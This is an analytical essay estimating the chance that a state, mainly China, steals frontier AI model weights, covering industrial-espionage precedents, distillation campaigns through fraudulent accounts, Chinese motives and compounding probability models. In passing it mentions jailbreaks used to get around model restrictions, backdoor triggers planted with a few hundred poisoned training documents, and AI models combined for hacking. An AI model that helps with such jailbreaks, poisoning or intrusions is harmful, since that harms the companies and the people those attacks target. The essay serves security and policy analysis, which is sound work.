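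The theft of AMSC's software is the closest industrial parallel to stealing a model. Sinovel could run the stolen code in turbines it already made, and it arranged to hire the engineer who took the code so that he could adapt it. A state with a stolen model would also need some skilled people to set up the software that runs it and spread the work over many chips. Chinese companies already do this every day with their own large models, so they would need much less help than a country starting from nothing.

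The argument still applies to anything China wanted to do beyond running the model. Weights don't contain the experience needed to train a better successor, so a single theft would give China a temporary gain. Algorithmic secrets are an intermediate case, because some can be stated in a sentence while others depend on a researcher's sense of which experiments are worth trying.

That protection may be getting weaker. Lohn points out that companies are writing down more of their employees' tacit knowledge so that AI agents can use it, and hackers can steal those files. AI companies use such agents more than almost anyone. An intruder who copied the weights and the agents' working notes might learn a good deal about how to build the next model.

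Tacit knowledge also helps explain why only one or two of the 12 firms lost something usable, since most of their technology would not work straight from a file. Model weights would, so a larger share of successful thefts from AI companies should yield something usable, although weights are harder to reach than ordinary technical documents. The usability of stolen weights raises the estimate, while the choice of famous cases and the number of privately motivated thieves lower it. Overall, industrial espionage supports an estimate of a 3% to 10% chance each year that a state steals a usable frontier model from at least one leading American company, with a best estimate of about 5%. The range implies a 6% to 19% chance of theft within two years and 14% to 41% within five.

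## Whether China would choose to steal weights

The historical rates of theft apply to AI only if China wants a frontier model about as badly as earlier spies wanted bomb designs and turbine software. China's leaders don't announce what they want stolen, so outsiders have to infer it from what China would gain or lose from a theft and from how Chinese companies already behave. This section is about the chance of a serious attempt, meaning an operation of at least OC4 that aims to copy a frontier model's weights. Spying on a company's email or research methods is much more likely and doesn't count.

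### A race for cheap, widely used models

In his April 2026 testimony, Lohn said that China had limited reasons to steal AI until recently because its goal was different from that of American companies. American companies want the most capable systems whatever the cost, since they hope to build AI that can replace much of the workforce and improve itself. China wants as many people as possible to use its models, a strategy that can succeed with the second-best model. Chinese companies give away models that are cheap to develop and good enough for many purposes, and even large American firms run them on their own servers. This takes business from American AI companies and weakens the leverage the United States would have as the world's main supplier.

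China also keeps some American AI out. Its internet filters block American chatbots, and in April the US Commerce Secretary told the Senate that China had bought none of the advanced chips that Washington had recently made available. Lohn thinks the Communist Party wants to build up Chinese suppliers even if that means shortages for now. The Party may also fear that a foreign model contains hidden triggers that make it misbehave. Researchers have found that 250 documents in the training data are enough to plant such a trigger.

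But Lohn thinks China may still be interested. He calls its incentives "mixed", because Chinese companies have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of chips and the government has tempted or pressured researchers to move to China. He also thinks the motive for theft is growing, mainly because of AI's ability to hack. In 2025 an AI system from the company XBow found more software vulnerabilities than any human on a leading public ranking. China also had no way to buy access to Mythos Preview.

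Lohn adds that hackers could also break into the AI companies to steal their lists of thousands of unfixed vulnerabilities. These lists make the companies more attractive to hackers but may make the weights a less attractive target, because a list is tiny compared with a model and a spy agency could use it the day it was stolen.

Lohn's description of the race may already be going out of date. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* (July 2026) cites a Reuters report that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. It describes three ways Beijing might treat the first Chinese model that hacks as well as Mythos, including keeping it secret for the government's own use. Four of the newsletter's writers put the chance of that at 10%, 15%, 20% and 45%. A government that would hoard its own best model would presumably also value a stolen one.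 But three of the four thought Beijing would probably let companies use the model, perhaps after a delay, which fits Lohn's view that China cares most about wide use.

### The case against bothering

Chinese companies have stayed close behind the American leaders through their own work, which limits what they could gain by stealing weights. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, their models have trailed by about seven months on average since 2023. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind, depending on the test (Uren 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). Moonshot's Kimi K3, released that month, ranked third in the world on one widely used index.

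These comparisons mostly cover models that outsiders can test, but a thief could take a better internal model. A lead of a few months may also matter more in future. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that American companies could build a lead of 12 to 24 months as AI takes over more of the work of improving AI, provided the government tightens controls on chips and stops distillation. Anthropic was lobbying for those policies, so it had a reason to make the lead sound valuable and fragile. But if the gap widens that much, China will have much more to gain from stealing a model.

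A stolen model also becomes outdated quickly. If Chinese companies are seven months behind when a theft begins and the copying takes two months, as in Dean's example, China gains a five-month advantage. If they are four months behind, the advantage is two months. An operation that took 18 months, as the Stasi's hunt for a memory chip did, would gain nothing.

Spies don't have to decide which model to steal before they begin. They can spend a year getting into a company, then take whatever model is newest, and they may be able to return for the next one. A few months' advantage is also more useful to a spy agency than to a company selling a chatbot, because hackers could use the model to break into hundreds of networks and stay in them long after it was obsolete.

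China's shortage of chips would limit some uses of a stolen model. Just Security cites an estimate that the United States has about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China 14%. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts Huawei's total output of AI computing power in 2026 at 4% of Nvidia's. China could not offer a stolen American model to hundreds of millions of people without taking chips from its own companies' models. Some of those companies rent computing power abroad, but running a stolen model in a foreign data centre would risk exposing the theft.

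But a hacking unit or a research group would need only a small part of China's 14%, so the shortage of chips is mainly a reason not to steal a model to sell it.

The last deterrent is retaliation. The United States could bar Chinese AI companies from buying American technology or freeze their assets, but it has been timid so far. In June 2026, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department was about to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to its trade blacklist. The administration held back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing, according to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026). China can also retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which American industry cannot easily replace.

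Washington might respond more strongly to weight theft than to distillation. Lohn is unsure whether distillation breaks American laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage, but breaking into a company and copying its main product clearly would. The specialists in Dean's second poll gave the American government a roughly even chance of learning of a theft within a month. China's leaders therefore can't count on secrecy, but they have stolen military and commercial secrets for decades and faced fairly mild consequences. The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking came during a credible threat of sanctions, so another one might work again.

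Fear of hidden triggers in stolen weights would deter China less than it might seem. A spy agency could run the model on an isolated network and check whether the software vulnerabilities it reports exist. Chinese companies already train on answers from American models, even though an American company could poison those answers.

Whether theft makes sense depends largely on what China wants the model for.

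| Purpose | What the weights would add | Easier ways to get much of the same |
|---|---|---|
| Improving Chinese companies' models | Unlimited answers, with the reasoning visible | Distillation, their own research |
| Hacking | Secret use of a model that is not on sale | Stolen lists of vulnerabilities, Chinese models, American models used through false accounts |
| Training a better successor | Some help with research, but not the methods | Stealing algorithmic secrets, hiring researchers |
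| Finding out what American AI can do | Direct tests of an unreleased model | Access through a contractor or customer |

Even for hacking, China has alternatives to stealing weights. Lohn describes a Chinese attacker who combined about 20 AI models, each with its own task, to attack real targets. The attacker used Anthropic's models without stealing them, but Anthropic could see the activity and stop it. China's best reason to steal weights is therefore to hack with an unreleased model that nobody in America can monitor or cut off, while its weakest is to help its companies sell better chatbots.

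### The distillation campaigns

The best public evidence of what China is willing to do comes from distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had linked each campaign to a company with high confidence. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched data from others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

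Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, according to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). DeepSeek's R1 used an estimated 6.4 billion tokens in the stage of training that teaches a model to imitate good answers. The campaigns were therefore large enough to matter if the companies used most of what they collected.

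On 23 April, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sent federal agencies a memo accusing foreign entities, "principally based in China", of industrial-scale distillation. He said they used jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions, and proxy accounts to avoid detection (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*). The next day, the State Department reportedly sent Beijing a formal message about the alleged campaign (Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*).

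These warnings had little visible effect. Anthropic later told American lawmakers that operators linked to Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts. That is more exchanges than in the three earlier campaigns combined, and almost all of them came after the memo.

The NSA, CISA and FBI went further in their September advisory. They called distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and judged that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

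All these accusations concern distillation, which copies a model through its outputs, not theft of its weights. Some officials blur the difference by describing distillation as theft. Kratsios wrote in July of "stealing proprietary US technology", and a State Department official called Moonshot's conduct a "heist" (Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

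Government awareness is also very different from government direction. The advisory offers no public evidence even of awareness, though the agencies may have secret evidence. CNAS notes that the three companies Anthropic named in February used similar methods and suggests they may have coordinated, but they may instead have used the same suppliers. According to Uren, the grey market sells Chinese customers access to Claude at 70% to 90% below the official price. Students, professors and programmers use it, and some intermediaries sell records of their customers' conversations to AI developers. A Chinese company can therefore get a lot of training data without help from the state, or even without running its own campaign.

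### Chinese denials and outside doubts

In April, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman called the accusations groundless and said they smeared the achievements of China's AI industry (O'Brien, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*, 2026). After the September advisory, the ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to the country's own technological strength (Associated Press, *China hits back at U.S. claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*, 2026).

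The Commerce Ministry also called the allegations groundless, but it defended distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies for it (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). A government that calls the practice normal is unlikely to stop it, whether or not it knew about these campaigns.

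Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, offered a more specific defence, joking that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable 5 became public on 1 July and Kimi K3 came out on 15 July. The timing is a good argument against Kimi K3 being mostly a copy of Fable 5. It doesn't rule out some copying, because Fable 5 had first appeared in June, before American export controls interrupted access to it, and a developer can add another model's answers late in training. MiniMax needed only a day to switch to a new version of Claude.

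The advisory also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. DeepSeek had released the original R1 and V3 by January 2025. The agencies may have meant later updates to those models, but the mistake is a reason not to rely on the list's details.

Several people outside the Chinese companies doubt that distillation explains much of their progress. Dean Ball, who leads work on long-term strategy at OpenAI, wrote that Kimi K3's performance could not "be explained away by distillation". His opinion is more credible because his employer is one of the companies complaining about distillation. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, an essay from June 2026, accepts that answers from frontier models are a useful way to start teaching a model to reason, but argues that losing them would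 not hold Chinese developers back much. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* also expects that losing them would cause only a temporary setback, which would hurt the independent start-ups more than the big technology companies. Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today* that developers can increasingly learn from open-weight models instead of closed American ones.

Distillation probably saves Chinese companies some months and a good deal of money, but the advisory's claim that it is the core of their strategy goes beyond the public evidence. CNAS gives the best argument for a large effect, that capable companies in a very competitive market would not spend so much on distillation if it did little for them. But this shows only that distillation is worth its price, which is low on the grey market. Measuring the effect properly would require training the same Chinese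 model twice, with and without the answers from American models. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders don't have the data or the starting model.

### Does distillation make theft more likely?

People draw opposite conclusions from these campaigns. Some see evidence of intent to steal. Chinese companies wanted American capabilities enough to create tens of thousands of false accounts, and they continued after the White House objected. A government that tolerates this may also be willing to order a theft. Others see distillation as a substitute for theft. If Chinese companies can get much of what they want by querying models through cheap accounts, their government has less reason to risk a difficult break-in.

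Chinese companies' distillation of American models is weak evidence that China intends to steal weights, because the state would probably make that decision, and the companies would want to distil for commercial reasons whether or not the state planned a theft. Suppose there is a 95% chance of seeing distillation on this scale if the state will attempt a theft in the next two years, and an 80% chance if it won't. Someone who thought an attempt 42% likely should then raise that only to 46%, since (0.42 × 0.95) / (0.42 × 0.95 + 0.58 × 0.8) is about 0.46.

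The argument that distillation can substitute for theft is convincing for ordinary commercial models but not for models that only a small group can use, because China can't distil a model it can't query. A stolen copy would also be better for distillation than a grey-market account, because nobody could block it or secretly alter its answers, as the September advisory recommends doing to suspected distillers. At RAND's 2024 figure of under half a cent per thousand tokens, generating 400 billion tokens from a stolen model would cost less than $2 million in computing. Today's best models may cost several times more to run, but the bill would still be small for a large technology company and less than the cost of stealing the model.

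Some invented figures illustrate how the two effects of distillation compare. Suppose that, without distillation, there is a 35% chance that China's security services attempt a theft within two years for their own purposes, and a separate 20% chance of an attempt to help Chinese industry. The chance of at least one attempt is then 1 - 0.65 × 0.8, or 48%. If distillation halves the chance of an attempt to help industry, the total falls to 1 - 0.65 × 0.9, or about 42%. Treating the distillation campaigns as weak evidence of intent to steal raises it back to 46%. With these figures the two effects nearly cancel, so distillation is a poor guide to the probability of theft.

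The calculation also suggests that if American companies blocked distillation completely, the industrial motive for stealing weights would return and attempts would become somewhat more likely. This is no reason to leave distillation alone, but a company that blocks it should expect more attempts to reach the weights through its servers and staff.

Better evidence would come from a period when distillation is harder. If distillation is a substitute for theft, attempts to steal weights should increase after American companies close off the grey market or keep more models private. If distillation and theft reflect the same determination, they should rise and fall together. The interruption in access to Fable 5 in June 2026 was too short to test this, because a serious espionage operation takes months to prepare.

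Knowing what intruders look for inside an AI company would also help. Hackers who read email and copy research notes are probably after secrets, while hackers who map the systems that store weights, or recruit the few people with access to them, are preparing to steal weights. Proof that a Chinese intelligence agency had directed a distillation campaign would considerably strengthen the intent reading. American companies and intelligence agencies may have such evidence, but little of it is public. Lohn said that distillation and hacking threats were both growing against all the major developers. That fits the view that both come from the same determination a little better than the view that distillation is simply a substitute for stealing weights, though he did not say what the hackers wanted.

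### Russia and other states

China is the most likely thief, but Russia could also try. Russia has some of the world's most capable hackers and less to lose than China from being caught, because it is already under heavy Western sanctions. It also has no AI company near the frontier, and Anthropic describes China as the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly skilled companies trying to build frontier models. A stolen model would therefore improve Russia's AI capabilities more than China's, and Russian spy agencies could use it for hacking even though the country has few advanced chips.

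Russia also has reasons not to steal weights. Its spies and hackers are busy with the war in Ukraine. Uren gives this as a reason to doubt that the state was behind a damaging 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which the *New York Times* had attributed to Russian hackers. Russia can also download Chinese open-weight models for free, and these are only months behind the best American ones. Few Russian companies could build on a stolen model, so Russia's motive would be almost entirely military or intelligence-related.

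Smaller states may prefer to plant or recruit an insider, which takes less technical skill than a large hacking operation. The case of the Saudi engineer at OpenAI would be an example if the government proves its charges. American allies such as Israel also have capable spy agencies, but they can usually buy access or ask for it, and stealing a model would risk a valuable relationship.

A 10% chance that some state other than China makes a serious attempt within two years seems reasonable. If this is independent of what China does, it raises the overall chance of an attempt from 46% to 1 - 0.54 × 0.9, or about 51%. Since the inputs are mostly guesses, any overall estimate from a third to two-thirds is defensible. The chance is probably rising, because the hacking motive that Lohn describes hardly existed before 2025 and gets stronger with each model that American companies keep to themselves.

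## How the estimates combine into one probability

The polls, the historical cases and the evidence about China's motives support different annual rates of theft. A simple model helps to show where people disagree. Let a be the chance that some state makes a serious attempt (an operation of at least OC4) in a given year, and s the chance that the attempt yields a usable copy of a frontier model. The annual hazard is then a × s, and the chance of theft within n years is

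1 - (1 - a × s)^n

The model assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails within a year, and that the years are independent of one another.

### Three positions over three years

All the inputs in this table are illustrative.

| Case | Attempt in a year (a) | Success (s) | Annual hazard | Theft within three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 20% | 4% | 12% |
| Middle | 50% | 40% | 20% | 49% |
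| High | 80% | 60% | 48% | 86% |

The low case suits someone who thinks China can get most of what it wants from distillation and its own research, and expects companies to fairly soon build the kind of protection Brundage describes. The middle case is close to the more worried forecasters' view, since 20% a year is the top of the range the published forecasts suggest.

The high case assumes that the companies are effectively open to attackers. Harjas (2026) argues in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that a state's hackers could easily steal the companies' secrets, because much weaker attackers have already broken in. In July 2026 the security start-up Hacktron took over the accounts of two OpenAI employees and reportedly reached the company's internal code. This is good evidence that the early steps of a theft are easy. But Hacktron did not take any weights,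 and its success is not evidence of how often China will try.

The earlier estimates of motives and defences fall between the low and middle cases. They gave roughly even odds that a state makes a serious attempt within two years, and roughly even odds that a standard state operation succeeds against a company at SL3 with loose limits on outgoing data. Multiplying the two gives a 25% chance of theft in two years, which is about 13% a year, or 35% over three years. The historical rates are lower, at 3% to 10% a year, or 9% to 27% over three years.

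### Why compounding can mislead

The formula treats the risk in each year as independent of the other years, but a company with a serious hidden weakness this year will probably still have it next year.

Suppose there is a 50% chance of an attempt each year, and the companies' defences are equally likely to be good, so that an attempt succeeds 5% of the time, or bad, so that it succeeds 75% of the time. The average chance that an attempt succeeds is 40%, the same as in the middle case. The chance of theft over three years is 7% if the defences are good and 76% if they are bad. The average is 41%, compared with 49% in the middle case.

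The difference arises because a year without a theft makes it more likely that the defences are good. After one such year, the probability that they are bad falls from 50% to 39%, so the hazard falls from 20% in the first year to 16% in the second. It falls to 13% in the third. In the middle case, the hazard stays at 20% every year.

China's intentions may also persist from year to year. Suppose China is either determined, with a 90% chance of trying to steal a model each year, or uninterested, with a 10% chance. Suppose also that the two are equally likely, however strong the defences are.

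| | Good defences | Bad defences |
|---|---|---|
| China uninterested | 1% | 21% |
| China determined | 13% | 97% |

The average of these four three-year figures is 33%, a third lower than in the middle case, even though the chance of an attempt in any one year is still 50% on average and the chance of success is still 40%.

The gap is wider over longer periods. Over ten years, the middle case gives an 89% chance of theft, while the version with good or bad defences gives 61%. But companies could rebuild their defences in that time and governments could change their minds, so the later years would depend less on the first, and a realistic figure would be somewhere between the two.

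### Several companies to steal from

The number of companies at the frontier has recently grown, so a state trying to steal a frontier model now has at least three targets. Tadepalli saw AI as a race between OpenAI and Anthropic until Google DeepMind's latest Gemini models caught up (*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, 2026).

Suppose that in any year when a state makes an attempt, it attacks all three companies, and each attack has a 40% chance of success. If the three results are independent, at least one attack succeeds in 78% of those years, and the chance of theft over three years rises from 49% to 78%. With only two companies, the three-year chance would be 69%. If all three results depend on the same weakness, the three-year chance stays at 49%.

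A state could also concentrate on the weakest company. If the chances of success against the three were 20%, 40% and 60%, and the state knew which was which, the three-year figure would be 66%. A figure between 49% and 66% seems more realistic than 78%, because three operations at once would need far more people and give the Americans more chances to notice. This adjustment applies only if s is the chance of success against a single company. An estimate of s for the whole industry already includes the extra targets.

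### When the period ends

Forecasts published in 2026 put the arrival of very powerful AI anywhere from 2027 to 2050. The earliest dates come from the *AI 2027* team. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that sometime in 2027 a company will have AI systems so good at research that it would rather lose all its human researchers than lose those systems. It also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, largely because of help from AI.

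The AI Futures Project's forecasts have changed quickly, so they could also change back. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in a single quarter. In August, even the team's most aggressive model put the chance of the speed-up that METR's report implied three months later at less than 4%.

Tadepalli argues that the METR report is evidence about automating AI research, and that AI may need data that is slow to collect to master other kinds of work. Anthropic staff reported working up to 12 times faster with AI, but such reports may be badly inflated. When OpenAI asked its researchers how much computing power or how many colleagues they would give up to keep the best AI, their answers implied a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of an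 automated researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

Other forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). The median date on Metaculus in early September was February 2033, according to a reader's comment on a blog post by the AI Futures Project (2026).

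The latest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In April and May, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047. But the experts also gave AI a 35% chance of being about as important as electricity by 2040, and another 35% chance of being at least as important as agriculture. The industrial revolution presumably falls between those two, so the survey implies a 35% to 70% chance of transformative AI by 2040. Transformative AI could come before AGI because the panel's definition of AGI is demanding, requiring an AI to outperform nine in ten professionals in every desk job at a reasonable cost.

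Forecasters have recently tended to underestimate AI progress, which is a reason to give the later dates less weight. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts did too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected in six months typically took between six and 18. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to reach 33% by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model reached it soon after the survey closed in December 2025. But test scores are much easier to improve than economies, so people who underestimated progress on tests may still be right about how quickly AI will change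 the world.

| End date | Years left | Low | Middle | Good or bad defences | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 1 | 4% | 20% | 20% | 48% |
| End of 2029 | 3 | 12% | 49% | 41% | 86% |
| Early 2033 | 6 | 22% | 74% | 54% | 98% |
| 2050 | 24 | 62% | Over 99% | 73% | Over 99% |

The bottom row assumes that nothing changes for 24 years, so it isn't a literal estimate. If the four dates have weights of 20%, 40%, 30% and 10%, the chance of theft is 18% in the low case, 56% in the middle case, 44% in the case where defences may be good or bad, and 83% in the high case. These are close to the three-year figures, so three years is a fair stand-in for an uncertain end date.

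### Faster progress and the rate of attempts

Faster progress gives a state less time to steal a model but a stronger motive to try, and the net effect depends on how much the rate of attempts rises. Suppose that slow progress leaves six years with a 30% chance of an attempt in each, and that attempts succeed 40% of the time. The chance of theft is then 54%. If fast progress leaves only two years but doubles the annual chance of an attempt to 60%, the chance of theft is 42%. The annual chance of an attempt would have to rise to 80% to keep the chance of theft at 54%.

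Intelligence services also need time to respond, as the Soviets did at Los Alamos. If AI accelerates suddenly and China has no people or hidden access inside the companies, the shorter time to steal a model probably matters more than the stronger motive to steal one. If it already has either, it could react within weeks. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trains an automated researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the method for training it, and perhaps the weights too.

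The danger may be greatest near the end of the period. Harjas argues that an automated researcher is the model most worth stealing, because the United States would lose its lead just when it needed time to work on safety. A deliberate slowdown, which Mowshowitz considers possible, would give thieves more time to steal a model but also give companies more time to improve their defences, so its net effect on theft is unclear.

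AI could raise or lower the chance of success. Hacktron reportedly used tools based on Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI, but defenders can use similar tools to find and fix weaknesses first. In his forecast for *AI 2027*, Dean predicts that the leading company's models will match a team of 250 top hackers on one-day tasks by August 2027, but he tentatively expects defence to be gaining an advantage over attack in 2028. In the middle case, a 40% chance of success gives a 49% chance of theft over three years. The chance of theft would rise to 66% if AI raised the chance of success to 60%, and fall to 33% if AI lowered it to 25%.

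### Which inputs matter most

The table starts from the middle case over three years and changes one input at a time. The inputs that change the probability most come first.

| Input | Range | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Years until transformative AI | 1 to 6 | 20% to 74% |
| Chance of an attempt each year | 20% to 80% | 22% to 69% |
| Chance of success | 20% to 60% | 27% to 66% |
| Three companies as targets | Fully linked to independent | 49% to 78% |
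| Dependence between years | Lasting differences in motive and defence, to none | 33% to 49% |

The ranking of the estimates depends on how wide their ranges are. The model multiplies the chance of an attempt by the chance of success, so both have the same effect on the result. The chance of an attempt ranks higher only because China's intentions seem harder to estimate than the companies' defences. Someone who thinks the chance of success could be anywhere from 5% to 75% would get results from 7% to 76%, and should rank the chance of success first.

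With these ranges, the arrival date of transformative AI affects the combined probability most, and knowing more about espionage doesn't narrow the range for that date. Two people could agree completely about China and the companies' security and still differ by 50 percentage points on the probability of theft because one expects transformative AI in 2027 and the other in 2033.

### From a theft to a publicly known theft

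The chance that the public learns of a theft before transformative AI arrives depends on how much time remains after the theft. The earlier guesses were that the public would know of 5% of thefts by the end of the year in which they happen, 20% a year later, 35% after two years and 45% after three. For a six-year period, suppose the share then rises to 50% after four years and 55% after five.

In the middle case over three years, the chance that the first theft happens in the first year is 20%, in the second 16% and in the third 12.8%. The chance that the public knows of it by the end is

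0.20 × 0.35 + 0.16 × 0.20 + 0.128 × 0.05 ≈ 11%

The same calculation gives about 2% in the low case and 22% in the high case. The length of the period affects the result even more.

| Years until transformative AI | Theft (middle case) | Theft that the public knows about in time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% |
| 3 | 49% | 11% |
| 6 | 74% | 30% |

If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2027, the public would hear of only about one in 20 thefts from that year before it arrives. Someone who expects it that soon can consistently think theft quite likely and a public report of it by then very unlikely. The figures leave out thefts before December 2026, which could still come to light, and any second theft, which would give the public another chance to find out.

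Another reason the 11% is probably too high is that the calculation assumes all thefts are equally easy to discover. A company that is easy to rob is also likely to be bad at noticing thefts. Experts in a discussion summarised by the Federation of American Scientists thought weak security left many laboratories open to "undetected compromise" as well as to intrusion. In the version of the calculation where defences are either good or bad, the chance of a publicly known theft within three years is 10%, and more than nine in ten thefts happen when defences are bad. If bad defences also halve the chance of discovery, the 10% falls to about 5%. The chance that the public also learns which state was responsible is lower still.
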